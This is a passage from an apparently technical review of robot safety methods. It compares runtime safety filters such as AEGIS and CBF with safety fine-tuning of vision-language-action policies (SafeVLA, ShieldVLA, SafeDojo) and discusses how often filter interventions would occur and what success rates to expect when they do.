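The filter looks worse here than in Hu and colleagues' tests, where it raised π0.5's success. One likely reason is that it had fewer collisions to prevent, since this policy avoided collisions in 64 percent of episodes without the filter, compared with only 17 percent for π0.5. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the AEGIS episodes in the Long suite apparently ended after 500 steps while the others could run longer. Excluding that suite, the filter still lowered task success from 54.5 to 38.8 percent.

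### Soft limits and hard constraints

Developers of filters object that this training does not ensure that any particular action is safe. Hu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on the model's probabilistic outputs. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that when a well-trained model meets a situation it cannot handle, nothing outside the model stops the unsafe action.

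SafeVLA's own tests support the objection. Changing only the colours of surfaces such as walls and floors raised the safety cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 3.1 per episode, above the limit of 2.3 used in training. For fetching, the cost rose from 9.0 to 15.3. That is still far below FLaRe's cost in ordinary scenes, so the policy had kept much of what it learned.

ShieldVLA was less affected by such changes. With new colours, its cost rose from 5.5 to 6.2 for fetching and fell slightly for finding an object. The ShieldVLA paper suggests that Q becomes more conservative when images look unfamiliar and steers the policy into recovery earlier. This can't be the explanation, because Q influences the policy only during training, and the policy was frozen in these tests.

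A different kind of study, *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), found the same weakness in policies that had learned to imitate a filter. Groups of three simulated agents running without a filter never collided among four obstacles, but with 16 agents the same policies collided in 2 to 13 percent of episodes.

Researchers who fine-tune policies reply that a filter can block a bad action but cannot teach the policy another way to do the task, so the policy will propose the same action next time. The AEGIS results in the SafeDojo study fit this argument. So do the results in *ShieldVLA* for VisionCBF, an earlier method that the paper groups with runtime filters on a fixed policy. VisionCBF had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five environments but a lower safe success rate in four of them. When the task was to find an object, VisionCBF had a cost of 1.2 and a safe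 success rate of 24 percent, compared with 45 percent for the policy without any safety training.

Some of these losses may reflect poor filters rather than a limit on what filters can do. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that looks ahead using an exact simulator of the scene. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, without retraining any of the VLAs. However, a robot in a real kitchen has no exact simulator of its surroundings.

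The difference between hard and soft constraints is also smaller in practice than in the mathematics. A CBF filter protects only against the obstacles and shapes in its model, and collisions still occurred in 18.5 percent of episodes with AEGIS in the SafeDojo comparison. Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. A filter that keeps the gripper away from a knife does not account for the robot knocking the knife off the table by bumping the table, but SafeVLA's cost does.

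The better argument for keeping the filter is that it fails for different reasons from the policy. A misplaced ellipsoid can mislead the filter and an unfamiliar wall colour can mislead the policy, but the two are unlikely to cause the same error at the same moment. Kim and colleagues propose external safeguards at several levels for a similar reason, and even *SafeDojo* recommends combining its approach with runtime monitoring and human oversight. It is therefore important to know how a fine-tuned policy behaves while a filter is running.

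### Would the filter have less to do?

None of the three studies added a runtime filter to its fine-tuned policy and counted interventions or recoveries. The SafeVLA experiments included no filter, ShieldVLA runs without one by design, and SafeDojo added AEGIS only to the starting policy. The claim that fine-tuning leads to fewer interventions is therefore an inference.

It is reasonable to expect safety fine-tuning to reduce filter interventions, since a policy that causes fewer collisions presumably proposes fewer of the actions that lead to them. But SafeVLA's training cost counts mostly contacts, while a filter acts before contact. A policy that always passes 3 cm from a 10 cm wide box has a cost of zero, yet AEGIS would push it away every time, because the ellipsoid it uses to represent the box extends 3.7 cm beyond the sides. To make interventions rare, a developer would have to include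 the filter's safety margin in the training cost, or penalise corrections directly, as CoFiT does.

The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' games with four-legged robots, where adding a filter raised the win rate of policies trained with a limit on expected violations. Those policies were small networks that took both players' positions as input, so the result may not carry over to a VLA that works from images.

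Even if interventions do become rare, the policy may handle them badly. Let p be the share of episodes with an intervention, q the success rate in those episodes and s the success rate in the rest. The overall success rate is

(1 − p) · s + p · q

Suppose the robot succeeds in 80 percent of episodes without a filter intervention (s) and 30 percent of episodes with one (q), and the filter intervenes in 80 percent of episodes (p). The overall success rate is then 40 percent. If fine-tuning cuts p to 20 percent and changes nothing else, the success rate rises to 70 percent. If q also falls to 10 percent, because the policy now has less experience near obstacles, the success rate is still 66 percent.

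The average therefore improves even though fine-tuning lowers the robot's success rate when the filter acts from 30 percent to 10 percent. In a home where something always stands in the way, p is 100 percent, so the robot's overall success rate would fall by the same amount.

Nobody has measured whether fine-tuning raises or lowers q. Fine-tuning could raise q because reinforcement learning lets the policy practise from states that its own mistakes lead to, and ShieldVLA explicitly trains the policy to move away from danger. But the policy is never held beside an obstacle during training while it tries to move forward, and Huang and colleagues blame this kind of gap for failures under a filter. SafeVLA's tendency to stop when it is lost would also be a drawback here. Stopping keeps the safety cost low, but the robot won't finish its task if it stops after every push from the filter.

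To find out, researchers would have to run the policy before and after fine-tuning, each time with and without the same filter, and record the success rate separately for episodes with an intervention. Ordinary test scenes might trigger the filter too rarely. If it acts in 5 percent of episodes, a test of 200 episodes would include only about ten with an intervention, too few to estimate q, so researchers would also need scenes with an obstacle placed where the filter is certain to act.
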